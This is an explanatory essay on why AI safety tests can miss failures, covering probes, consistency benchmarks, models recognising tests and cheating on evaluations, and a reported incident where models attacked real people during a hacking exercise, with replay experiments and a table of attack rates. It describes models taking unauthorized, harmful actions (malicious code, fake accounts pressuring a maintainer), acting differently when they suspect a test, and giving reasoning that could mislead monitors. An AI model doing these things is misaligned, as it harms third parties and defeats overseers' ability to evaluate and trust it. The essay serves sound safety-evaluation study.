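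Testers who can read a model's internal values may be able to look for the condition directly. They often use a probe, a small classifier that estimates from those values whether, for example, the model is treating a message as coming from an accountant.

Suppose a probe flags 90% of the inputs that meet a condition and 1% of those that don't. If one input in 1,000 meets the condition, a set of 100,000 contains 100 that do. The probe flags 90 of these, along with 999 others. Only about 8% of the flagged inputs meet the condition, but reading 1,089 inputs is much easier than reading 100,000. The tester finds 90 examples this way, while a random sample of 1,000 inputs would contain about one.

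But testers need examples of a condition to build the probe and to measure that it finds 90% of the cases, so it helps most with conditions they already suspect and can produce on purpose. A probe for people who falsely claim to be accountants would not detect that the assistant also trusts anyone who claims to be the owner's doctor, if the model represents the two differently.

### Right once and right every time

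Scores on ordinary benchmarks usually measure how often a model answers a question correctly on a single try. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) examined what these scores leave out. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and grouped the questions into families of four that are closely related.

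The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. When success required consistent answers across repeated tries and all variants in a family, the same five succeeded on an average of only 85.8% of families. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

Some of this drop is simple arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right 88.5% of the time. The result is still informative, because a model could also score 97% by always failing the same 3% of questions, which users could learn to avoid. These five models, however, solved every family when they had several tries, so their errors were not confined to families they could never solve. Seeing the payment assistant read a landlord's invoice correctly once is therefore weak evidence that it will read next month's correctly, even if the two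 look almost the same.

### When a model can recognize a test

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how AI systems perform in tests and how they behave in use. They report that reliable safety testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of cyberattack skills. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, and recognizing a test may make it look safer than it is.

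A model that can recognize tests is a particularly bad case of Srivastava's problem. Suppose the condition is that the model classifies a situation as real use. If it recognizes every test, ε is 0, while δ may be close to 1. The bound is then about L/4, no matter how many tests are run.

An incident at UK AISI let researchers study how models behave when they may or may not believe a situation is real. In one evaluation, models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network but also had access to the real internet. UK AISI ran this challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, a model took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with the company's model Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted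 malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), this caused no real-world harm.

The nine runs out of 43 can't be used to estimate how often Mythos 5 would do this for ordinary customers, because the challenge called for hacking and UK AISI ran it without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic applies to its generally released models. Mythos 5 had described its real targets as "personas" within the exercise. This suggested the hypothesis that it attacked only because it wrongly believed they were simulated, and would have stopped if it had known they were real.

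*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident with simulated tools. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They then either let the model continue the task or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

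With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the limits. But it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 additions. It usually stopped when the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", though it still attacked in three of 25 replays.

Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between what models said and what they did in just three models. Either way, a test that asks a model whether an action is wrong can be a poor guide to whether the model will take it. The same problem affects some of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, who used multiple-choice questions to study whether models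 would seek power or resist being shut down. They warn that the answers may not reflect what models do in more open situations.

Reading the models' written reasoning helped explain the behavior but would not have reliably predicted it. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 also gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers use these assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such reasoning could mislead a monitor that relies on it.

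### What a score of zero can mean

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues then placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise, and examined why models sometimes held back.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
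| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the limits or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the limits or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the limits or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the limits or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the limits or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but it supports different predictions about each model. GPT-5.5 held back from attacking mainly because it ran into obstacles or expected to, such as being unable to create an account. It might therefore attack in a situation with fewer obstacles, and a later version might attack if it were better at getting around them. Opus 5.5's stated reasons sound more reassuring.

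However, the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that they were in a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether the newer models behave better or only recognize such tests better. More runs of the same kind would not settle the question, because they would narrow the statistical limit on how often Opus 5.5 attacks when it suspects a test, but not on how often it attacks when it does not.

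Other models' suspicions may have distorted the results in the opposite direction. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. A model that believes nothing is real may do things it would avoid in real use, so its 32% could be too high. But the task's limits ruled out an attack even in a simulation, and some models also conclude in real use that they are in one. The researchers therefore recommend treating misbehavior in tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

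### Tests that copy real work and trials in real use

One response is to make tests look more like real work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage. A realistic setting gives a model fewer reasons to suspect a test, but finding no failures in n trials is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3/n. The model may also behave differently in deployment because of something the simulation left out.

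Developers can instead learn from real use, starting with a small group of users and close monitoring. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes how Anthropic reviewed an earlier model, Mythos Preview, for 24 hours before its own staff could use it widely as an agent. The most concerning behaviors appeared only afterward, during monitored internal use. Anthropic had worried most about long tasks involving network access, which were hard to examine in so short a time.

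A gradual release removes much of the difference between tests and use, since the inputs come from real users. Each stage also limits how many people a failure can affect. But the next stage may bring in different users, and it is usually much larger. By Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, someone who knows only that a system has not failed so far should expect about a 1 in 11 chance that a stage ten times as large as all previous use will pass without a failure. A company can accept those odds if it can detect and reverse the failures, as a bank can with some mistaken payments. Some failures cannot be reversed, such as an email that discloses a medical secret.
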